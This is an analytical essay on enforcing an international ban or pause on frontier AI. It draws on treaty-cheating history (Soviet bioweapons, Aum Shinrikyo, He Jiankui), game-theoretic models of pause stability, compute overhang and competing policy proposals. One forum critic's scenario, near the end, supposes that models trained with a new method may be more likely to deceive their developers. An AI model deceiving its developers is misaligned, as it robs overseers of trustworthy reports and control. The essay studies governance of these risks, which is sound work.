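A ban weakens covert state projects least, because a government that secretly breaks an agreement won't enforce it against itself. A state has the money for such a project and, the estimates above suggest, could hide anything from a few thousand chips to more than a million. Skilled people are harder to find. MIRI puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 and thinks that only a few hundred of them are critical to progress at the frontier. A ban would put many of these people out of work, but a secret programme couldn't advertise for them. The state could instead draft its own scientists and punish anyone who talked. It could also build on stolen models. Scher doubts that companies' security would stop a well-resourced state from taking them.

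Established companies depend on thousands of employees, investors who expect accounts, and customers who expect products, none of which they can hide. MIRI imagines OpenAI becoming a company that only builds products on existing models, with a few American and Chinese auditors on its premises. The American nuclear regulator has similarly kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. A company might still pass off forbidden research as product work. Scher suggests using AI to review companies' code and having several employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no such research is under way, though he thinks the statements would do little against a competent cheat.

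Rogue researchers need the fewest resources. Scher expects them to progress slowly, if at all, unless they find a new approach of the kind Byrnes describes. A ban would take away their jobs, legal access to large clusters and most of their collaborators. MIRI proposes that developers report every training run above 10^22 FLOP, along with the code, so that inspectors can check it against a list of approved methods. A rogue group could then no longer rent a large monitored cluster to test a new algorithm at scale. Scher thinks a few of these researchers would publish their results on principle, which would make them easy to find but would also give every covert project their methods.

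A ban therefore removes the companies that obey it, whether or not they are careful. The selection argument depends on law-abiding companies also being careful. They probably are to some extent, but a company can follow the law scrupulously and still have cut corners in a race that was legal at the time.

### How much research would remain

Scher guesses that making frontier AI research a crime would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its former level. He reasons that people and companies usually obey criminal law, partly because they weigh the chance and consequences of getting caught. He also expects that the work would carry a stigma and that investors would pull out. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how credible the enforcement is.

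If algorithmic progress slowed to a tenth of its current rate, the limit that lasts eight years in the earlier example would last 79. But progress need not fall in proportion to effort. MIRI offers another gut estimate, that progress in frontier algorithms would drop to perhaps a third of its current rate if the 500 most important researchers stopped work. The limit would then last about 24 years. The estimate also implies that these 500 people account for two thirds of all progress.

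Comparing the two guesses shows a weakness in the first, which measures total effort but not who the remaining researchers are or whether they work together. Ten per cent of 5,000 researchers is also 500. If those 500 were hobbyists scattered around the world, research would nearly stop, whereas a state that gathered the 500 best researchers in one institute could keep most of the progress.

Criminal penalties also do not deter software, so once AI systems can do the research themselves, the amount that continues under a ban will depend more on hidden chips than on how many people fear prison. The estimate also leaves out the possibility that a government responds to a ban by doing more of the forbidden work, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

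### States that cheated

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, forbids developing or producing biological weapons. The United States had already renounced its programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then built what Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, calls in *Biohazard* the largest and most advanced biological warfare establishment in the world. Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organisation at the centre of that establishment, ran more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. According to the Federation of American Scientists, between 1,000 and 2,000 of its scientists were experts on deadly pathogens.

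The convention did not cause this expansion. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. The official records are still secret, so his explanation is partly conjecture. He thinks leading biologists promised new weapons to get support for genetic engineering, in which the country had fallen behind. Officers who wanted to keep the programme probably argued that the Americans had only pretended to close theirs and had moved it to companies and universities. This was false, but the convention gave neither side a way to check, because the two superpowers had removed verification from Britain's draft.

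The programme needed large equipment, including 20,000-litre fermenters, but a factory could use the same equipment to make vaccines. Slides from a book presentation hosted by the University of Maryland (2019) describe how the institutes maintained their cover. About 15% of their work really was civilian. Staff with a little more access heard that the institute worked on defence against biological attack. Only a few officially knew the truth, though one senior scientist thought any adult would have guessed it. At Vector, the main virus laboratory, 30 of the 4,200 employees had the necessary clearance.

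Even so, the program stayed secret for a long time. An anthrax accident at Sverdlovsk in 1979 raised suspicions, but the government covered it up. No defector emerged from Biopreparat until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, revealed that the effort was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. The example in the previous section assumed that each person who knows about a covert project has a 0.1% chance per year of reporting it. At that rate, Vector alone would have produced about four informants a year. The true rate in a closed state can evidently be far lower, so there is reason to doubt how much whistleblowers would help against the most capable violators.

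Despite its size, the programme achieved less than it set out to. Its scientists had tested genetically modified agents by 1990, but the Soviet Union stockpiled only older, unmodified ones. Secrecy may have been one reason. According to an ISSF roundtable on biological weapons, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that secrecy, rigid planning, shortages and political interference all constrained Soviet work. This is modest evidence that covert research is slow. However, the older agents included smallpox and plague, so the programme was still extremely dangerous.

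Secret nuclear programmes have needed more distinctive inputs, because a bomb takes enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes specialised plants that few suppliers can equip. Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea all did secret nuclear work while they belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which they had promised not to build nuclear weapons. UN inspectors uncovered the full extent of Iraq's programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. An Iranian opposition group exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, while it was still under construction. In 2003, Western governments intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts on its way to Libya, which gave up its programme soon afterwards. Of the four, only North Korea went on to build a bomb, and it left the treaty before its first test in 2006. Any programmes that were never discovered are missing from this record, so it may make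 detection look more reliable than it is.

Compute has something in common with both kinds of weapon. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare missile silos, which are easy to see and have no other use, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer or a weapon. A large training cluster is as conspicuous as heavy industry, but the same chips can do permitted or forbidden work. Which case a covert AI project resembles more depends on how much compute it needs. A project that needs 90,000 H100s for a year has to buy, power and cool an industrial plant, much like a country that enriches uranium. One that needs 90 could fit inside an ordinary research institute and would be even harder for neighbours to notice than a Soviet laboratory was.

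### A cult and a university laboratory

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect that came to believe it should hasten the end of the world, is a good test of what a rich and ruthless private group can do. It had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, when its wealth was ¥100 billion (roughly $1 billion), according to a police estimate reported in The Japan Times (2020). The sect spent millions of dollars on biological and chemical weapons. The project was illegal even without a special treaty because the weapons were meant for mass murder.

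The biological weapons failed. Bleek writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that members brewed an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid meant to contain botulinum toxin and sprayed it from trucks around Tokyo, apparently without harming anyone. One member nearly drowned in a fermenting tank but showed no sign of illness. The cult later spread anthrax, but used a harmless vaccine strain. The head of the programme had studied virology at doctoral level but lacked practical experience with bacteria. Secrecy also hindered the programme. The cult could have tried to order dangerous strains from a legitimate collection, but it presumably feared that police would trace the purchase, so it searched for them in soil instead.

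The cult's chemists did better and made sarin, a nerve gas. Members used it to kill seven people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and twelve on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The subway attack injured 5,500. Chemical weapons experts told staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that tens of thousands could have died if the cult had not made mistakes with the mixture and the way it released the gas (*Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 1995).

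Aum's inputs were easy to see. The cult had about two dozen properties in Japan, and its production plants stank. Neighbours complained in 1993 when a foul-smelling substance rained down from one of its buildings. Police took samples but did not test them until after the subway attack. In July 1994 they went to investigate another smell near a compound, but did not pursue the matter after the cult refused to let them in. Inspectors looking for hidden AI projects could also fail to follow up on warning signs, and a cluster of a few hundred chips would produce far fewer of them than Aum's plants, whose fumes killed vegetation.

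The last case required even smaller inputs. In November 2018 the world learned that He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on human embryos and that twin girls had been born. For this he needed a university laboratory, a fertility clinic, a published technique and eight willing couples. The rules were less clear than the outrage afterwards implied. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment* (2018) explains that the United States and most of Europe effectively banned such pregnancies, while Chinese guidelines prohibited embryo research that "violates ethical or moral principles". A well-known American report had said in 2017 that trials might be permissible under strict conditions.

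Cohen (2019), in *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’*, reports that about sixty people outside the study knew or suspected what He Jiankui was doing. Several tried to talk him out of it. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello, on hearing of the pregnancy, replied that he was glad but would "rather not be kept in the loop on this". The news broke only when the twins were a month old, after a journalist found the project in a Chinese registry of clinical trials, where He Jiankui had posted it himself.

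People who learn of forbidden research may not report it if they aren't sure it is forbidden or don't know whom to tell. AI could have the same problem, since MIRI admits that it does not yet have a good definition of the research its agreement would restrict. The geneticist George Church remarked that He Jiankui "had an awful lot of company to be called a 'rogue'". He Jiankui had also looked respectable until the story broke, so dividing researchers into careful insiders and careless outsiders would have done little to predict who would break the rule.

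He Jiankui lost his university post and the leadership of his company after the scandal over his gene-edited babies, and the stigma seems to have deterred others. *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*, an article in Biopolitical Times, which opposes the practice, reports no known births of gene-edited babies since. That restraint is impressive because a single laboratory can do the editing. But few people had much to gain by copying him, and the restraint is weakening. Undark (2026) describes three start-ups that considered editing embryos for pregnancy, one of which has since closed after its founders fell out. Another, Preventive, is looking for countries with looser rules, such as the United Arab Emirates, according to *Build-A-Baby* in Viterbi Conversations in Ethics. Its founder says it is still doing preclinical research and aims to prevent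 severe diseases. These companies have investors and public spokesmen, which suggests that open challenges can also weaken a norm.

Stigma deters most people, which is enough when each violation does limited harm. Two or three gene-edited babies do not endanger the rest of humanity. But if a single violator could build an uncontrollable AI in one laboratory, the norm would have failed even if it had held for seven years and stopped everyone else.

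### Whether criminals would hire dismissed researchers

A commenter on MIRI's proposal asked how anyone would stop a Latin American drug cartel from building superintelligence. Cartels are rich, are interested in unusual weapons and have survived decades of attempts to destroy them. The commenter argued that a ban would leave plenty of idle chips for sale and a surprising number of AI researchers ready to defect.

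MIRI conceded that this was "a non-trivial problem" but disputed most of the details. Its proposed agreement would let people keep running existing models on monitored chips, so chips would still have legal buyers. MIRI argued that governments would crack down on smuggling, as they do with materials for other weapons, and that the few people who know how to build a frontier model would face pressure from friends and colleagues as well as the police.

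Biopreparat provides some evidence on how dismissed weapons scientists behave. More than half of its scientific staff left after the Soviet Union collapsed, and in 1997 Iran tried hard to recruit at two of the main institutes. The University of Maryland slides count only ten to twelve people known to have gone to Iran, none of them from the four major institutes. About half went on short contracts that the Russian authorities knew about. Many others found work in Western laboratories, which may be the main reason so few accepted Iran's offers. A government that bans AI research could limit the temptation to continue it elsewhere by paying researchers for other work, including inspection. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence*, point out that international weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year while senior engineers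 at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectorates can't match those salaries today, but hiring would be easier once the companies had stopped paying for the forbidden work.

A lack of money would not stop a cartel. Aum's fortune was about thirty times the $31 million cost of the network that Rahman simulated, which could carry out a training run of 10^25 FLOP. Aum failed with biological weapons because its members lacked hands-on laboratory skills. AI research also takes experience, but much of the knowledge is in published code that anyone can copy, and AI models can increasingly supply the rest. MIRI's reply is therefore strong for a system that needs tens of thousands of chips and a large expert staff, but it becomes weaker as the compute requirement falls and as AI takes over the research.

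### Whether fear would restrain governments

To restrain states, MIRI's plan relies largely on fear of superintelligence. MIRI expects leaders who believe it would kill everyone to spend billions on better verification, accept intrusive inspections and threaten to destroy the AI infrastructure of any country that refuses inspection. The plan uses both deterrence by denial, through chip controls that make a covert project less likely to succeed, and deterrence by punishment, through sanctions and air strikes. A government that thought its own secret project would be fatal would not need deterring. Biological weapons are different because their makers expect to harm somebody else.

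The Soviet record is less encouraging about how frightened leaders respond. In 1937 the deputy director of the country's main biological weapons institute caught plague in an experiment, travelled to Moscow and infected two people. All three died. The Kremlin concluded that the institute endangered the capital and moved it to an island. Leonid Brezhnev, who led the country when the programme expanded, was so afraid of nuclear weapons that he trembled during exercises, according to a Soviet general quoted by Zilinskas. He responded by leaving military decisions to his defence minister.

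Fear of a rival can also outweigh fear of the technology. Zilinskas's account suggests that a false belief in a secret American programme helped persuade Soviet officers to expand their own. Governments under an AI agreement might likewise continue development because each suspects the other of hiding a project. Some people have suggested that the international authorities run a closely supervised project, with only as many chips as a covert one might have, to find out how far cheats could have got. MIRI's author is torn about this, finding that it sometimes sounds like sensible security testing and sometimes like proposing that "the good guys should chase a ghost off of a cliff".

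Daley describes when rivals might accept monitoring without sharing MIRI's beliefs. If neither the United States nor China expects a small lead to last, both gain from knowing what the other is doing, because surprises could hurt them both. If one of them thinks a lead in AI could become permanent, it has a reason to hide its work. Superintelligence might well offer such a lead to anyone who could control it. Governments that think it can't be controlled would therefore be the easiest to restrain, and those that are only worried about it might be the hardest, since they would take the danger as proof of its power.

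Deterrence by punishment also requires a government willing to accuse the violator. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that countries do not use their right to demand a surprise inspection when a great power backs the suspect. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. That would help with sites the monitors can already see, but not with chips they don't know about.

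Even a leader who wants to comply has to control the people who run the programme. By November 1986, under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Politburo was planning to destroy the Soviet Union's biological weapons stockpiles and production lines. The military and Biopreparat won repeated extensions, and the advanced research never stopped. Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in 1992 and promised to fire the officials who had run it, but he never fired them. Scher suggests that heads of government publicly declare secret AI development a serious crime, even when a superior orders it. The staff of a covert project would then at least know that their orders were illegal.

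## What happens as a restriction lasts or ends

An agreement can get harder to keep even if nobody has broken it. If both governments keep adding chips, one that cheats in the third year can move faster than one that cheated in the first. When the restriction ends, developers can also use those chips to make up lost ground. How much limiting new chips would help with either problem depends on how much compute a dangerous system needs.

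### Why an agreement weakens with time

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause agreed between two rival countries, a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up knowledge from the leader. Its rate of progress is

own research + δ × (L − F),

where L and F are the leader's and the follower's levels of capability, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. In the main example δ is 10.6%, and diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress.

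Diffusion fades as the follower catches up, because there is less left to copy. If the leader halts when the gap is G, and the follower's own research has a constant speed a, the follower draws level after

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months.

A leader that is six months ahead can therefore stop for more than six months. Gan chose the follower's research speed so that catching up takes 12 months. That figure comes from the AI Futures Project's judgement, not from data.

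If both countries stop, the gap between them stays the same, but Gan assumes that each country's compute keeps doubling every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so each year of the pause doubles how fast the follower could work if it cheated. A secret project that starts on the first day of the pause needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. One that starts after a year needs 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. The leader has that long to discover the project and respond.

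Gan then asks whether both governments would pay for enough monitoring. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other does nothing. Inspectors discover a secret project at an average rate of m times a month, so the chance that they find it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). The other country then resumes development, which leaves the cheat with only the racing payoff. Complying is the better choice if

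e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0,

so m has to be at least 0.383/w. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. But monitoring costs each government 27m in the same units, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. That limits m to 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only while w is at least 6.9 months, and the follower's catch-up time falls below that in month 18.9.

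The table shows how the date moves when Gan changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
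| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement in the example would not fail in month 31.8, because too little of the 36-month pause would remain for a cheater to catch up.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan picked the payoffs and costs for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The finding that the time to respond shrinks while the visible gap stays the same is more robust, but it also depends on some assumptions.

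One assumption is that a follower gains something important by overtaking a leader that has stopped. In Gan's example, the leader could ignore a cheating follower for the full 36 months, restart on schedule, and still be the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts, in month 39.6. So the shrinking window matters only if even a temporary lead is valuable, perhaps for military reasons.

The follower also has a growing national stock of chips. Its own research starts slowly, at about the rate that 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce, and speeds up as its hardware grows and its AI gets better at research. But both countries' AI stays frozen while they comply, so a project that starts later in the pause catches up faster only because it has more hardware. A covert project limited to a fixed stock of hidden chips would not get this benefit from waiting, although it would still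 gain from any better algorithms it could copy. Tracking new chips therefore limits how much faster a later project could catch up, even if inspectors never find all the old ones.

The threat to resume development has to be believable, too. When Gan replaces the invented risks with ones based on the AI Futures Project's figures, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader facing those odds would rather keep waiting than race, so the threat doesn't deter cheating until safety research has made racing less dangerous. With these figures, the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Fear of AI makes governments more willing to pause, but it also weakens any threat to resume development. MIRI's plan avoids this problem by threatening sanctions and air strikes instead.

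Deterrence in this model is also weaker than it sounds. At the lowest level of monitoring that makes cheating unattractive, a cheat still has a 68% chance of succeeding. To cut that to 10% at the start of the pause, m would have to be about 0.19, three and a half times the most that either government would pay for. Such deterrence might be enough for an ordinary arms treaty, but it is little comfort if one successful cheat could be fatal for everyone.

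### Catching up after a pause

Compute overhang is a stock of hardware or ideas that would allow a sudden jump in capability once a restriction ends. Suppose governments forbid larger training runs for five years while chips keep improving. When the ban ends, developers could train with far more compute than before, and AI capabilities might jump to roughly where they would have been without the ban.

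The main uncertainty in *Cruxes for overhang*, an analysis by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, is how far AI development would catch up after a pause. Developers might jump straight to where the old trend would have taken them, or they might continue from where they stopped at the old rate, in which case a two-year pause delays everything by two years. AI Impacts expects something in between. A training run of 10^28 FLOP goes better if the developer did one of 10^27 the year before. Progress also brings in revenue, investors, talented staff and AI tools that speed up research, and a pause interrupts all of these.

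The size of any jump also depends on whether and how the limit ends. There is no jump if the limit stays in force and nobody evades it, and only a small one if regulators raise it gradually. A fixed expiry date, a court ruling or a scare about a foreign rival could remove the limit all at once.

It is also unclear how much worse a jump is than steady progress. AI Impacts compares two years of steady progress with two years of no progress followed by the same total progress all at once. The jump looks worse for safety, because researchers learn most from models that are close to being dangerous, and they would have the least time with those models.

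Paul Christiano expects developers to recover a good part of any delay. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he argues that a long, global and well-enforced pause would significantly reduce risk if it also stopped production of some kinds of computing hardware. He finds a pause on large training runs in the West alone, with no limit on hardware, much harder to judge, because it could lead to faster growth later and push development into countries with laxer rules. When a reader questioned this, he replied that the open question was whether developers would eventually make up 10%, 50% or 90% of the lost progress.

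The growth rates used earlier roughly show how such percentages could arise. Without a pause, the compute used to train leading models grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, for a combined 15-fold. If the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, as sales recently have, and the largest training run after the pause uses the same share of that stock as before, developers could immediately recover the fraction of lost progress shown in the table, measured on a logarithmic scale.

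| What continues during the pause | Share of lost progress recovered at once |
|---|---|
| Chip production and algorithmic research | 74% |
| Algorithmic research only | 41% |
| Chip production only | 34% |
| Neither | 0% |

These shares are the same however long the pause lasts. They are probably too high, because they ignore the practice and investment that developers would have missed. They could be too low if developers put a larger share of the world's chips into a single run after the pause. On these figures, stopping chip production nearly halves the jump, but developers still recover two fifths of the delay through better algorithms.

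### Whether other technologies jumped after a pause

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* examined several hundred graphs of technological progress, looking for cases where an outside event stopped progress and a rapid catch-up followed. It found no good example. The closest was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. After a jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, record speeds rose very fast for two years, but did not quite return to the old trend. In the paper's discussion, a reader later found a possible case in the American navy between the world wars, and perhaps another in the Italian navy, but none in the other great powers' navies.

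AI Impacts suggests several reasons why such jumps are rare. Governments usually extend temporary bans or replace them with other rules. In 1974, for example, American scientists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and a year later they replaced the moratorium with strict guidelines. A ban also drives away investors and students, who may not return when it ends. And if the banned technology was a major source of demand for some input, progress on that input slows too. AI is one of the largest markets for graphics chips, so a halt to AI development should slow the improvement of chips.

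One reader of AI Impacts objected that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. This objection is strongest against a cap on training runs alone, because companies would still buy chips to serve customers and demand for hardware might hardly fall.

Historically, national laws have also lasted better than treaties. A legislature has to vote to repeal a law, but a single government can wreck a treaty by leaving it. The AI Futures Project estimates a roughly 48% chance that its own proposed deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*.

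### Dry tinder

That deal would let countries keep building monitored data centres while holding back better algorithms. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares this to stopping a fire at the gates of a city and then filling the city with wooden structures. The chips would run permitted models while the deal lasted, but if it broke down, their owners could switch them to AI research.

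Davidson is concerned about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that each advance speeds up the next. Under the plan, the world's compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. From this, Davidson calculates that the explosion would run 25 times faster if the deal failed in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it failed in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year might then take two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040.

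The figure of 600 is probably too high. As a commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* notes, if an experiment takes a week to give a result, extra chips won't make it finish sooner. Under Gan's assumption that research speed rises with the square root of compute, 10,000 times the compute would make research only 100 times faster. Even then, a year's progress would take less than four days, which is hardly enough time for two governments to discuss what is happening.

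Such speed would also make the deal less stable, because a government that thought its rival could build superintelligence in a week would be tempted to move first. The plan adds to the danger by requiring companies to publish even the methods it forbids them to use, since a cheat could adopt all of them at once. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* reaches a similar conclusion with a simple model of spare money, hardware and software. In that model, if powerful AI is close, holding back software can make the eventual explosion much faster, because developers can run more AI researchers from the start.

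To address this problem, the AI Futures Project proposes putting each country's data centres where the other can destroy them if it detects cheating. Davidson doubts that governments would carry out the attack. Fear of retaliation stops nuclear powers from attacking each other, and the same fear would hold back a country that had been cheated. The attack would also wreck much of both economies, and the cheating country might already have copied its best models elsewhere.

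How serious this is depends on what would have happened otherwise. Davidson accepts that speed hardly matters if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to cause extinction. But if the risk were 10%, and a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, the extra chips would create a danger that did not exist before. He leans towards halting hardware growth first, partly because governments could allow more chips later far more easily than they could destroy existing ones.

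### When fewer chips would help

Halting hardware growth prevents a jump only if the dangerous system needs more compute than developers already own. The 1.7 million H100-equivalents OpenAI had at the end of 2025, running at 35% of their peak speed, would take about three weeks to perform 10^27 FLOP and more than 50 years to perform 10^30 FLOP.

If a dangerous system takes 10^30 FLOP to build, a freeze on chip production would leave every company unable to build one when it ended, unless algorithms had improved a great deal in the meantime. If it takes 10^27, existing chips are enough, and the freeze would only reduce the number of copies a developer could run and slow the research that followed. To prevent the system from being built, governments would have to monitor or remove the chips that companies already had.

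In Gan's analysis, the time to respond similarly depends on how much compute research needs. If neither country adds chips, the follower's potential research speed stays constant and the time to respond does not shrink. Such a freeze is useful when research needs so much compute that the follower starts out slow. When research needs little compute, the follower can work nearly as fast as the leader from the beginning. In the example where both have equal compute, the follower catches up in 4.4 months, so the time to respond is too short from the first day, and a freeze does not lengthen it.

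### What a delay has to achieve

A delay lowers risk if people learn to make AI safer more quickly than new dangers build up. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, turns this into a test. Let H be the total danger still ahead, m the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and w the danger of keeping existing models in use for that month. An extra month is worth taking if

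m × H > w.

Gan applies the test to an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing top experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe if nobody slows down. At the start, a month's delay lowers the overall risk if that month's safety research removes 0.17% of the danger ahead. Near month 16, the research has to remove 8.6%, because the models in use have become more dangerous and there is less danger left to prevent. Gan assumes that research removes 8.6% a month throughout, so delay lowers the risk until about month 16. Gan derived that rate from the AI Futures Project's guess that strict regulation would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, not from a measurement.

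An early pause is best if what researchers learn during it still applies to later models. But if half of that knowledge becomes useless as AI advances, and research on the strongest models is three times as productive as research on the first ones, the best time to begin a 12-month pause moves from the start of the period to month 9. Christiano likewise thinks a year of pause now is worth much less than a year of pause later.

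Catching up quickly after a pause can lower risk. In Gan's example, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by almost five percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so developers afterwards spend less time at each dangerous level. The same pause raises the risk if it begins after month 12.8. These results assume that doubling the speed of progress only doubles the danger per month. If the danger rises more steeply, as people who worry about overhang expect, even the early pause could raise the risk.

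A delay also deprives people of some of AI's benefits. The cheapest policy that Gan examines for keeping the monthly risk below a fixed ceiling would cost customers 4.1% of the value of AI services over five years, but about half of that value over the first two. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the interests of people alive today, many of whom advanced AI might save from ageing and disease. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many of his models, the best course is to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Someone who gives weight to future generations would accept a much longer delay.

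Finally, the safety work has to be finished before a covert project succeeds. By the earlier estimates, a project with 500,000 hidden H100s would wait about six months for a system that needs 10^28 FLOP today and about five years for one that needs 10^30. A three-year pause to make AI safe would end about two and a half years too late in the first case and about two years early in the second.

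## Whether to restrict compute, algorithms or both

How long a restriction delays a dangerous AI system depends on how much hardware a covert project can hide and how quickly better algorithms reduce the amount it needs. Three recent proposals differ on whether governments should limit hardware, research into algorithms, or both. How well each would work depends on how much compute a dangerous system needs.

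### MIRI's draft agreement limits both

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft from November 2025, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Owners would have to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 at 2025 prices, in a monitored facility. The coalition would also prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes the agreement harder to verify, with exemptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

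The cap is low enough that the agreement would forbid anyone from repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. MIRI chose a low figure because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous system, and setting the cap too high could be disastrous.

MIRI would restrict research as well as compute because AI improves through both better algorithms and larger training runs. Under a research ban alone, companies could still run existing methods at ever larger scale, while a compute cap alone would weaken as algorithms improved. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today will take 10^24 in a little over six years. Eventually home computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous. MIRI doubts that governments could monitor them and thinks it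 would be wrong to try.

Algorithmic progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of ordinary progress. Regulators would have little warning of a jump like that. A method unlike today's might need so little compute that it would fall below the cap.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that steady algorithmic progress is a weaker reason for a research ban than MIRI thinks. Work by Gundlach and colleagues implies that efficiency grew 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 (about 3.5-fold a year) as training runs got larger, but only 155-fold (about 1.9-fold a year) for runs of a fixed 10^18 FLOP. At the slower rate, the compute required would take 11 years to fall from 10^27 to 10^24 FLOP.

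MIRI's cap might not benefit much, because it is a million times higher than 10^18 FLOP, and developers below it could still use many inventions that only help in larger runs. On the other hand, most of the 155-fold gain came from the one-time switch to the Transformer. But a slow average rate doesn't rule out sudden jumps or new methods, which are now the better reasons for restricting research.

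The draft also mainly restricts training, which MIRI acknowledges is a weakness. If someone has already trained a model that can do much of AI research by itself, governments also have to control how people run existing models, which takes more intrusive inspection. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that such a model may be close.

### Plan A lets compute grow and holds algorithms back

The AI Futures Project takes almost the opposite approach to hardware in Plan A, the policy its *AI 2040* scenario recommends. According to Forethought, the largest training runs under the plan would grow from about 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035, while governments would try to slow the improvement of algorithms. Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo said in an interview that the plan's four principles are to buy time, make research transparent, spread AI widely, and keep the progress reversible (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

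The AI Futures Project would rather AI progress came from more chips than from better algorithms, because algorithms leak and a covert project can copy them at almost no expense, which it can't do with a data centre.

Plan A doesn't halt AI, because it expects any deal to collapse eventually. As a precedent, Astral Codex Ten cites New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026. Under the plan, developers would keep advancing AI until the mid-2030s, pause once their systems matched the best human experts, and use those systems for safety research. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt the plan.

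It is unclear how governments would slow algorithmic progress. Under the plan, they would read each other's research and agree to ban whatever looks dangerous. They would also require companies to publish their methods, which should reduce the reward for finding new ones. But the freedom to publish also attracts researchers, and companies such as DeepMind once had to allow it to hire them. Romeo Dean, another co-author of the plan, has accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

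One critic in the forum discussion of the plan imagined how such regulation might go. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a method that makes its model smoother to use. Academics tell the American regulator that the model also seems smarter, but the regulator has only 200 staff and many other complaints. European and American companies have copied the method by the time the regulator raises the matter with India. Later tests provide hints that models trained this way may be more likely to deceive their developers, and the American president has to decide whether to threaten other countries over a disputed test score. The critic guesses that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by at most a factor of two, and that the companies most willing to bend the rules would pull ahead.

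Forethought adds that growing compute makes better algorithms harder to suppress. If an invention saves more compute in larger runs, its advantage becomes more obvious as runs grow. At today's scale, even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM, so researchers who had missed the idea in 2017 would probably have found it by now. Under Plan A, training runs would grow a millionfold, and researchers would then be asked not to use the better algorithms they found.

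### The reverse proposal cuts the supply of chips

A staff member at Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, proposed that governments instead tightly restrict the supply of compute and let algorithms improve, expecting a shortage of chips to slow research as well. The staff member thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. The AI Futures Project agrees, in a *Plan A* follow-up post on further research, that limiting compute would be easier to enforce than its own plan. Limiting compute would also avoid leaving a vast stock of chips available for a race if the deal collapsed.

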